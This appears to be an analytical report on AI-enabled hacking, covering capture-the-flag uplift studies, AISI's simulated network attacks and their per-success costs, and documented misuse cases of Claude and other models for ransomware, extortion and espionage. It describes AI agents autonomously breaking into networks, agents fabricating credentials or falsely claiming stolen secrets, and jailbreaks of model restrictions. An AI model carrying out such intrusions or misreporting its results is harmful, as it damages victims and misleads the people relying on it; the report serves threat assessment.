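On this evidence, AI lets weaker teams solve challenges they otherwise couldn't and lets strong teams work faster. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

However, the teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI. People who set up an AI agent for a competition are probably keener than the average entrant, and more than half of the human-only teams solved nothing. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI-assisted teams solved 27% and human-only teams 16%, a ratio of only 1.7. The "top 5%" are the teams that did best in this competition, not necessarily the most skilled beforehand, and 5% of 120 is only six teams. Hack The Box also sells training to companies, and its report urges them to train their staff.

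### When the agent does the whole task

Much of the experts' advantage in these competitions came from guiding a model step by step, which matters less when an agent guides itself. Tang and colleagues report one test of the advantage that remains. The developers of the best agent retried the five challenges it had failed, this time letting a person intervene occasionally. This solved two of them, which would have moved the agent from second place to first. In one, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a graphical display, which its computer didn't have. An experienced reverse engineer got the agent to read the program's code instead.

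The agent solved twelve challenges without expert help and two more with it. The developers had the advantage of knowing in advance which challenges needed help. A beginner might not have noticed that the agent was stuck, but it didn't get stuck on most of the challenges.

A beginner can also make a model's results worse. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with access to models did much better than beginners with only the internet, but often worse than the models alone.

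More recent agents have caught up with experts on at least some tasks. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the same two programs that Basque's participants had analysed, without human help. A model passed if the test could rule out that it was more than one point worse, out of seven, than the best human analysts, which is better evidence of similarity than failing to find a difference. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed on both programs. Kimi K3 is an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run where its maker can't monitor it.

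Both programs were small, with fewer than 500 lines of code. The strong agents read large amounts of code and rarely returned to it, which becomes difficult when a program is too big for the model to hold at once. Among 4,000 real programs, between 2% and 39%, depending on the type of program, were too big even for a model that can take in a million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Experts may keep their advantage for longer on programs this large.

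Experts may also keep their advantage on unusual software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that models do best on the kinds of software they saw in training, such as browsers and popular web frameworks, and probably worst on software such as medical devices and regional banking systems. An attacker who knows one of those fields could use a model to examine systems that the model's makers don't understand well enough to check. Tarn's web shop is probably closer to the software that models handle well, where a beginner's agent needs the least help.

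Security professionals disagree about how much skill people still need to use the strongest models. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW says the models work best with a person whose skill matches theirs. In the same article, Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks argues that hackers won't face the learning curve that companies do, because they already know how to exploit software. Both could be right, in which case AI can help skilled criminals more than it helps ordinary companies, even while it lets beginners do things they couldn't do in 2025.

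### Practice targets and real victims

Someone solving a capture-the-flag challenge knows that there is a way in, and finding the hidden token confirms that they found it. At a real company, an agent might spend its whole budget on a system with no usable flaw. Challenges also have no defenders who could lock the attacker out. Sperisen and colleagues think that such tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong agents, and that future tests should include people defending the system, although these are much more expensive to build and their results depend on how good the defenders are. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the newest models have since beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

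Getting in is only part of the crime, and neither RAND study tested anything like the Uber hackers' bargaining. A beginner may also be unable to tell what traces an agent has left. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a novice who breached 14 companies with AI but left serious flaws in the work.

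## What does an AI-run attack cost, and how fast is that changing?

AI companies charge by the token, so anyone who sends an agent to attack a practice network knows what the attempt cost. RAND paid under $20 for a whole set of exercises. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which commissioned RAND's trial, has published prices and success rates for longer attacks on simulated company networks.

### The 32-step network

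AISI's best-known simulation, The Last Ones, is a company network of about twenty machines. The agent starts inside it with low-level access and has to complete 32 steps to take over the network. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours, though AISI gives 20 hours in later posts.

With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens, which takes money but no skill, improved results by up to 59%. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. Those 22 would have taken the expert about 6 of the 14 hours, so the remaining ten made up more than half of the work.

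The early-2026 price of about £65 a run comes from a joint post by AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. AISI announced the post in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* priced a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at roughly $85, about the same amount. None of those runs completed the attack, so £65 paid for only part of one.

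Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). A month later, a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. The best models of early 2026 had averaged at most 1.4 of that attack's 7 steps.

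*Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) reports that by late July, four publicly released closed models had finished the 32-step network. The best two finished it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had finished it in 1 of 10.

Crosley found no published price for any completed run of this network. Mythos Preview's list prices were five times those of Opus, so scaling up the $85 run gives about $425. The writer Drew Breunig had estimated $12,500 per attempt by multiplying the 100 million tokens by $125 per million, Mythos Preview's price for the text it writes. That is far too high, because an agent mostly reads, going back over its own history at every step, and providers give large discounts on repeated text.

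### Price per run and price per success

If each attempt has the same chance of working, the average cost of a success is

cost per success = cost per run ÷ success rate

A £65 run that works one time in ten costs £650 per success. At an estimated $425 per run, each success by Mythos Preview cost about $1,400 in April and $700 in May. The cost halved because the newer version succeeded twice as often at the same price per run.

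Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* analyzes two of the company's own test challenges. In one, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. In the other, which involved lateral movement and a known vulnerability, it succeeded in about 4% of runs at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. A successful run in the second challenge cost only $7.15, so more than 99% of the $965 went on failed runs. Failed runs cost more because an agent stops when it reaches the goal but otherwise keeps running until it hits its limit.

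Irregular argues that both challenges should count as practically solved if attackers can retry freely and don't care which victim they get. This doesn't apply to a challenge that no run has solved, though failure after spending $10,000 is stronger evidence that the model can't solve it than failure after spending $2.

The £650 is an average, and an unlucky attacker will pay more. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Raising that chance to 90% takes 22 attempts, which cost £1,430.

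Retrying against the same company also works only if failure is a matter of chance. Suppose an agent breaks into one company in ten because one in ten has a weakness it can use. A criminal who attacks them all still pays £650 per success. But if Tarn Cycles isn't one of the weak companies, an attacker who wants only Tarn could keep paying £65 per attempt and never get in. Published success rates come from repeated runs against the same network, so they don't measure how success varies between companies.

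An attacker also has to decide when to abandon a run. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs on shorter tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. As the limit rose, the cost per success first fell because more runs had time to finish, then increased because hopeless runs used up the extra money. The post gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every run used its full budget, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens with the short runs and 167 million with the long ones. A criminal with many target companies may therefore do better to give up early on each, while someone set on a single company needs the long runs.

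### Costs missing from the bill

Published prices cover the use of the model. They leave out the attacker's preparation, the time people spend supervising, and what the attacker loses when somebody notices. Here is an illustration for the £65 run that works one time in ten:

| Cost | Per run | Per success |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees | £65 | £650 |
| Half an hour of a person's time at £40 an hour | £20 | £200 |
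| 5% chance of losing £500 worth of accounts and equipment | £25 | £250 |
| £2,000 of preparation, spread over ten successes | | £200 |
| Total | | £1,300 |

The total is twice the model fees. Fourteen hours of an expert's work at £100 an hour would cost £1,400, so the agent is hardly cheaper at these made-up rates. The attacker gains more from being able to start a hundred agents on the same evening, because a hundred experts may not be available at any price.

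Crosley describes a real session in which a researcher at Anthropic used an open-weight model to build a working exploit for a flaw that Chrome's makers had already fixed. The model ran for eight hours, which would have cost $20.40 in fees, and the researcher spent 20 minutes on it. At $50 an hour, those 20 minutes would add nearly $17. This was a single session by a skilled person, so it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

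Criminals may also pay less than the advertised price. The NCSC says AI is reducing real attackers' costs, partly because they use cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

### Replayed thefts

Of the AI-run attacks that could steal large sums, those on cryptocurrency cost the least. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically, and a flaw in one can let a thief empty it within minutes. For *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 541 real thefts and rebuilt the state of the blockchain just before each one, so that AI agents could attempt the theft without touching anyone's money.

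In the June 2026 results, the top agent, which used GPT-5.5, scored 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on writing patches. It made $57.4 million in simulated profit across 200 cases and cost $2.39 per case to run, or about $478 in total.

The 43.7% is the average share of the original thief's profit that the agent took, so two half-successful thefts count the same as one complete theft. Dividing $2.39 by 43.7%, which gives $5.47, therefore doesn't yield the price per success. Huang and colleagues told the agents which function contained the flaw and what type of flaw it was, so the $2.39 leaves out the cost of finding the flaw and of searching contracts where an attacker would find nothing. The thefts were also public, and the models' training data may have included accounts of some of them.

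The patching score comes from a smaller set of cases and a different test, in which a patch had to block the theft without breaking legitimate transactions. So the gap between 43.7% and 23.4% doesn't mean attacking is nearly twice as easy as defending.

### When only the hardest step gets cheaper

An agent can make an attack cheaper without completing it. Irregular argues that the steps needing specialists, such as finding flaws and building exploits, have always been the bottleneck, so a model that speeds up those steps lowers the cost even if people do the rest.

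Suppose an attack takes 20 hours of a specialist's time at $200 an hour and 30 hours of ordinary work at $30 an hour. The specialist costs $4,000 and the ordinary work costs $900, for a total of $4,900. If a model does all the ordinary work for free but can't do the specialist's part, the total falls only to $4,000. If it instead does the specialist's part for $200, the total falls to $1,100. The ordinary work then accounts for $900 of that total and becomes the constraint, as bargaining with victims did in the earlier break-even calculation.

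The hardest step also determines how often the whole attack works. If an agent has a 5% chance of getting through that step and a 60% chance of getting through everything else, the attack succeeds 3% of the time. If the 5% rises to 50%, the attack succeeds 30% of the time. At £65 in model fees per run, the average cost per success then falls from about £2,170 to £217.

Tests that count only completed attacks don't measure partial progress. In AISI's April tests, Opus 4.6 never finished the 32-step network attack but completed 16 steps on average. A criminal who knew how to do the next step could have taken over where the model got stuck, then handed the work back to it.

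### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported results on a harder simulation, the network of a fictional research company with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took over the target part of the network in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The $168 median is a better guide than the $50 figure to what an attacker would pay.

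GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its price per success is about the same as its price per run. This is fairly good evidence that its true success rate on this network is above 78%, which would put the price per success at about $215 at most. The model also had to find its own way through the network, so the price includes the searching that the CyberChainBench figure omits.

| Test | Model | Published | Model fees per run | Result |
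|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | July 2026 | about $85 | No run finished |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | about $46 | No run finished |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | July 2026 | $1.19 | No run finished |
| Replayed blockchain thefts | GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | $2.39 | 43.7% of the original profit |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | $429 (median) | Every completed run succeeded |
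| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | $168 (median) | 12 of 12 succeeded |

### How fast is this changing?

The price of getting a given result has fallen. GPT-6.2 Astra did the same job as its predecessor for 61% less. But the price of a run hasn't always fallen. The runs that beat Zero Energy cost more than the £65 runs that failed on a weaker network a few months earlier.

Older abilities have become cheaper much faster. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, a 45-fold drop based on advertised prices. But on The Last Ones, DeepSeek's $1.19 runs didn't get as far as those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking.

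AISI measures progress with a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute hacking tasks 80% of the time. Every model gets 2.5 million tokens per task, so a model with a longer horizon can complete longer tasks with the same number of tokens.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends. At 4.7 months per doubling, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost two years. Mythos Preview, about seven months newer, solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model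 at the time, but that explains less than half of the jump.

AISI can no longer measure the best models properly with this set of tasks, because the longest takes an expert only 12 hours. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. The 4.7-month figure is fairly stable, since leaving out any one model gives a result between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Other groups have found similar rates. Results on software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply that the horizon doubles every 4.2 months. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research, using 291 hacking tasks, found a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. In Lyptus's study, one model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it could use 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, so estimates made with small token limits are probably too low.

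In April 2026 the British government wrote to business leaders about these findings. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) summarises them as capabilities "doubling every 4 months", which is looser than what AISI measured, the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model that can do tasks twice as long doesn't make attacks twice as frequent or half as expensive, so applying the doubling rate to Tarn's risk of a break-in would be guesswork.

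### Targets that don't fight back

The Last Ones has no defenders and no security software, and an agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. It also contains a route that its designers know will work. In April, AISI said that it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and that it planned to build simulations with active monitoring and real-time response.

Zero Energy has software that automatically looks for malicious activity on each machine, and the agents still got through. But Zorz lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. No person or AI responded to the intrusion. One Windows protection was switched off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a configuration mistake let the agents reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were also off, so a customer using the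 public version might not get the same result.

The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. Zero Energy is therefore not much like Tarn, which keeps its customer records with a cloud provider. Old machines and careless users would give an agent more ways in, but also more dead ends to pay for. The agents coped with a network they hadn't seen before by running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not observed in its earlier simulations. That is some evidence that they could handle unfamiliar systems, although corporate Windows networks are common.

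AISI's closest published test against real detection tools was an exercise on a copy of its own research platform in July 2026. For under £150 in tokens, agents found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data. According to Crosley, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced monitor identified some of their more aggressive behaviour as abnormal. It was a single exercise, but it suggests that the kind of product a small company might buy can miss an agent even when the agent makes no effort to hide.

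Defenders who respond would raise the attacker's costs, though perhaps not by enough to deter an attack. If they stopped nine out of ten attempts on a network like Zero Energy, model fees per successful attack would rise from $168 to $1,680, which a ransomware gang could easily afford. Closing the attacker's route for good would hurt the attacker more. Both responses require someone to be on duty, but Tarn's administrator works two days a week. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so an attack could start and finish while nobody was there.

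## What have attackers been caught doing with AI?

AISI's agents attacked invented companies. Evidence about real attacks comes mainly from AI developers and security firms. Developers can see what their customers ask for and ban those who misuse their models. Security firms investigate break-ins and sometimes find the attackers' own records. Both have little evidence about attackers who run open-weight models privately and leave no records for investigators to find.

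### 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for misusing Claude in cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to techniques in a public catalogue of attack methods from MITRE, an American non-profit.

They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that an attack succeeded. Because the factors are added instead of multiplied, someone who wrote working malware but never used it can still score highly.

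The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both periods. Most of the work was preparation. About two-thirds of the accounts had Claude help write malware, but only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement. That is a small share, given that by early 2026 Claude could get through a good part of AISI's simulated network. Many of these people may never have got into a real network. Others may have done the lateral movement by hand or with another company's model, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

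Technical skill was a weak predictor of risk. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score, to avoid comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. That means differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. This fits RAND's finding that an agent could solve its challenges without expert guidance. But the sample includes only people who were caught. If skilled attackers do their most dangerous work on open-weight models and ask Claude only about minor matters, they will have low scores or be missing from the sample, and skill will seem to matter less than it does.

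The rise from 33% to 56% is harder to interpret. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed, and a rough calculation shows how much better it would have to be. In the first period there were about two low-risk accounts for every riskier one. In the second, riskier accounts outnumbered low-risk ones by 56 to 44. If the attackers themselves had not changed at all, Anthropic would need to have become about 2.6 times better at catching and documenting the riskier ones, relative to the rest:

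(56 ÷ 44) ÷ (33 ÷ 67) ≈ 2.6

That is a large improvement, but in August 2025, around the end of the first period, Anthropic announced in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) that it was building new methods to detect people who used its coding agent for extortion. Better detection could therefore explain much of the rise, and perhaps all of it.

It seems unlikely that Anthropic just kept fuller records in the second period, because the number of techniques per account should then have gone up, and it stayed at 16. Requests for attack tools fell by 12%, while signs of activity inside a victim's network became more common. Guru and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary attackers are moving on to live operations, but better detection of live operations would produce the same shift.

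The 832 accounts are also only some of those that Anthropic banned. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours heavily used accounts over briefly used ones, so the percentages are best read as a description of Anthropic's files. The accounts using AI for lateral movement had higher scores, averaging 56.4 against 46.8 for the whole group, but this is unsurprising because scores rise with harm and with the size of the model's contribution.

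### Selling ransomware without being able to write it

Individual cases show more clearly what AI did for particular people. The least skilled of these people was a ransomware seller in the UK. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the seller had been offering ransomware on criminal forums since at least that January, for $400 to $1,200 depending on the package.

Claude wrote the ransomware's encryption and the parts that help it avoid security software. The seller appeared unable to write or fix these parts, but decided what to build, asked for improvements, advertised and dealt with customers. Anthropic names no victims, so the known harm is that anyone with a few hundred dollars could buy capable ransomware.

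Script kiddies have always relied on other people to write their tools, but the person selling the tools in this case had little more skill than a script kiddie. Anthropic judged that skill from the seller's conversations with a chatbot, however, and someone who asks for help with everything may be lazy rather than incapable.

### Extortion

The same report describes one criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent used the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, then wrote tailored ransom notes demanding from $75,000 to over $500,000. Working out what each victim could pay is part of the labour that made small victims unprofitable in the earlier break-even calculation. Anthropic does not say whether anybody paid, or who would have negotiated with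 the victims.

A year later the operations were much bigger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them used software to search 1.8 million Android apps for credentials that developers had left in them. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then collected sign-in tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work.

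The affiliates often did not understand the systems they had broken into. They gave an agent a goal, such as finding customer data, and let it explore, write the code it needed and keep trying. Glover and Mereacre had needed a proficient hacker to do this in their attack on Uber. In the report's cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents found and decided how to make money from it.

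A technology provider lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, and at an airline the thieves reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. The thefts were new in how little human work they took. But reaching 200 victims through one supplier is not in itself a sign that AI has made bigger thefts possible. ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before, and the conspiracy that Connor Moucka joined got into more than 165 organisations through one cloud company in 2024, when AI agents could do far less.

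Some of the affiliates also stole access to AI models from their victims and used it to run further attacks, in one case for about three weeks. These attackers would avoid the model fees in AISI's tests because someone else would be billed for them. Attackers who buy stolen access do have to pay. National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that Google found the price of stolen access on underground markets more than doubled in 2026.

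### Espionage

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. People picked the targets and built the software that directed the Claude agents, which carried out 80 to 90% of the tasks, from finding weaknesses to taking data. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Maschmeyer (2026) stresses that the agents failed against most of the targets. They sometimes made up credentials or claimed to have extracted secrets that were already public.

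The victims included government bodies and critical infrastructure in several countries, and Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum risk score of 100. The group had used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had used at least as many. Guru and colleagues attributed the difference in risk to the software around the AI agent, which let it carry on from one stage of the attack to the next without waiting for a person.

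The Russian group in Anthropic's September 2026 report achieved more. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a long-standing espionage group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. AI ran much of the phishing, sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material, and rebuilt the group's malware whenever a security product recognised it. A person chose each target and otherwise mostly adjusted the automated workflows.

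The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

Security researchers criticized Anthropic's November 2025 report for leaving out the technical details others would need to check it, and some wondered whether the story was made up. The 2026 report includes such details, so that complaint is weaker here. Microsoft had also independently described one of the Russian group's methods in July. However, Anthropic says it picked these cases because they were notable and novel, so they can't show what a typical attacker does. It also notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so more autonomous attacks aren't necessarily more harmful.

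### What other companies saw

Google's September 2026 findings look similar. Its researchers described an attacker who used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a mass credential theft in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker took thousands of credentials and that the agents dealt with technical problems without human help. The attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud systems before assembling the agents, so the six hours probably don't cover the whole attack.

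SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* identifies the attacker as a group called TeamPCP, while SiliconANGLE says only that the motive was probably financial. SecurityWeek also lists state-backed groups that used AI for more ordinary work. An Iranian group used it to find email addresses and translate messages for phishing, and a Chinese group used it to research important targets and fix failed commands.

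Google's chief threat analyst thinks it is safe to assume that every attacker now uses AI in some way (Woollacott, 2026, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). If so, we can learn very little from finding AI in an attack about whether it made a difference, because the attacker may only have used it to correct the grammar of an email.

In October the security company CrowdStrike described four groups that had used Claude and DeepSeek models in attacks between May and August. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting, says two of the groups had built sophisticated software around the models. One of these compromised at least 15 organisations in a campaign against Argentine healthcare. The other two groups were less skilled but still broke into several targets. This supports Anthropic's view that people no longer need much skill to break in, though it doesn't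 show how much more the skilled groups achieved.

CrowdStrike could study all four because they had left their systems open on the internet. Its evidence on a fifth attacker, the Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda, came from a server that kept exposing the agents' records. Careless attackers are therefore overrepresented in what the public knows.

Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations over 11 days in October 2026. The security company Red Code (2026) reports at least nine confirmed break-ins and says human operators coordinated several intrusions at once. Bot Mutiny's November article on CrowdStrike (2026) adds that the group got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and probably compromised a third. It also notes that no government or victim had publicly confirmed any of this.

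*The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026), an Axios article, collects several of the reports that were coming out every few days by mid-November. The FBI warned that attackers using a freely available agent system had sometimes gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Palo Alto Networks counted 25 operations against at least 19 organisations by Chinese-speaking hackers using a different system. Sabin also mentions an attack that infected about 178 major websites in less than a day, apparently without AI.

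Google then announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". The stage it said attackers had reached still involves at least one human operator, according to Mancini's *Google* (2026), an article in The Hill. In the article, Google's analyst said the attacks use no groundbreaking methods but exploit unfixed flaws faster and on a larger scale. Google, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks all sell protection against such attacks, and Google promoted its own in the same announcement.

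### More efficient or more effective?

Nearly everyone agrees the attackers' methods are old. Anthropic itself says its cases involved stolen credentials, unpatched devices and phishing, and that AI changed the cost of the labour. People disagree about how much that change in cost matters.

Maschmeyer distinguishes efficiency, which is doing more with less, from effectiveness, which is reliably getting in, achieving the intended result and avoiding detection. AI has clearly made attackers more efficient, but Maschmeyer sees little evidence that it has made them more effective, especially the most capable states. Attacking a strong target depends on deception, and language models reproduce patterns from their training data, which makes their output easier to recognise. They also produce false information. An expert team that hands its work to a model may therefore save some time but fail against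 its target.

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that AI makes existing kinds of attack faster and cheaper but doesn't create new ones. It says mid-level groups, which know enough to check a model's output but used to lack staff, benefit most. One of its examples is a Russian group that built a language model into its malware, though CrowdStrike found no meaningful gain in effectiveness.

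Success rates seem to support Maschmeyer, at least for two of the three campaigns with usable information:

| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Broken into | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state group, reported November 2025 | about 30 | "a small number" | not published |
| Lone hacktivist, spring 2026 | 42 | at least 14 | at least 33% |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | more than 200 | at least 9 | roughly 4% |

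These rates aren't really comparable, because CrowdStrike's 200 organisations include some where the attackers may have done little more than try passwords. But suppose they were. A team working by hand that attacks ten organisations and gets into three has a success rate of 30%. If the team then uses agents to attack 200 and gets into nine, its success rate falls to 4.5%, but it has three times as many victims.

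A criminal who will take money from anyone is better off using AI agents, but Maschmeyer's point about the 2025 campaign is that a spy who needs access to one particular ministry is worse off with them. The spy can still use both, by sending agents against everyone and assigning people to the ministry. Vapor Panda's intrusions into foreign ministries, in which people coordinated the agents, look something like this.

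The hacktivist is a harder case for the sceptics. Working alone, this French-speaking person attacked European political parties, media and the companies that supply their software, and stole data that included about 140,000 records of people's political opinions. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in common website software, and it worked on at least four sites. Anthropic judges that a year earlier such a campaign would have required many skilled operators. Nobody knows what this person could have done without Claude, but if Anthropic is right, Claude did more than save time.

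Other evidence has also partly superseded the CSIS article, which said in spring 2026 that AI was not producing zero-day exploits at scale. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case of an attacker having a zero-day exploit that Google believed AI had helped develop. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google may have prevented that. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese group, including two undergraduates, whose agents produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month. Some may have turned out to be nothing, but the group confirmed several flaws in a major security product in its own lab. One of the students had interned at a security company, so they fit CSIS's description of a capable middle tier fairly well.

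AI agents are still bad at hiding their attacks. Google's analyst told Sabin that autonomous attacks create a lot of suspicious activity, which should make them easier to catch, but that thieves may only need to get the data out before anyone stops them. Firms that respond to break-ins were so busy that some were turning victims away.

The Russian group's malware suggests that speed can sometimes make up for poor disguise. People have always rewritten malware after security products detected it, so automating this is an efficiency gain. But if the group releases a new version before defenders can recognise it, the group also avoids detection, which is part of what Maschmeyer means by effectiveness. Anthropic says only that this could work "at least in theory" and gives no figures for how long the rebuilt malware went undetected.

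Separating the two properly would require comparing similar attackers with and without AI. The closest comparison is between two break-ins at the Mexican government. In one, hackers used more than 1,000 prompts to guide Claude and ChatGPT and stole about 150 gigabytes of data. A month earlier, according to Maschmeyer, a different group had stolen more than 15 times as much without AI.

Gigabytes are a poor measure of damage, and the comparison leaves out how many people were involved. Maschmeyer describes the AI users as a small collective, while CSIS describes a single capable operator who broke into nine agencies. If the earlier group had fifteen people working for the same length of time, one person with AI stole about as much as each of them.

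Maschmeyer and Anthropic come closest to agreeing about companies like Tarn. Maschmeyer expects AI to boost ordinary crime, and expects small organisations that can't afford advanced defences to suffer most. Anthropic expects lower costs to make previously marginal targets worth attacking. Neither has much direct evidence for this, because their best-documented victims are ministries, airlines and software providers. A small company that paid a ransom without disclosing it would probably not appear in any of these reports.

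## Has AI changed cybercrime as a whole?

AI companies and security firms tend to publish their most striking cases. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (March 2026) instead studied ordinary cybercriminals in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, by reading what members of underground forums write to one another. They reported that AI had not lowered the skill barrier much by the end of 2025, and they advised governments and industry not to panic.

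### Reading the forums

The posts come from CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million messages copied from forums and chat channels and spanning over 15 years. Hughes and colleagues searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting a model to write software from plain-language requests). They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

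They then chose about 3,200 threads to read closely. They picked 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics that a computer had sorted the collection into. The other 2,603 were threads that a language model had labelled as being about vibe coding or hacking with AI, though about a fifth of those were irrelevant. The model had also labelled some threads as cases where AI had helped somebody overcome a barrier, but these labels were wrong so often that the researchers ignored them.

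The researchers found no credible account of anybody using a model to discover a new vulnerability, even though four-fifths of the threads came from the part of the collection most likely to contain boasts about AI-written attack tools. This sampling makes their main finding more convincing. Most people who praised AI could already program, and they used it for ordinary tasks such as finding errors, often in legitimate work.

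Chatbots sold as having no restrictions attracted many requests for free access but few reports of success. The apparent developers of one admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". From late 2024, methods for bypassing the restrictions on mainstream models rarely worked for more than a week. Hughes and colleagues think this nuisance has done a lot to stop beginners from using the models for crime on a large scale.

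### Why beginners gained so little

Script kiddies already had cheap or free scripts that other people had tested. Code from a chatbot might fail, and then they had to work out why.

Newcomers join hacking forums for company and a reputation as well as for instruction, and many members resent posts written by chatbots. This helps explain why AI has not replaced the forums as a place to learn hacking, though these social factors probably matter less to people who only want money.

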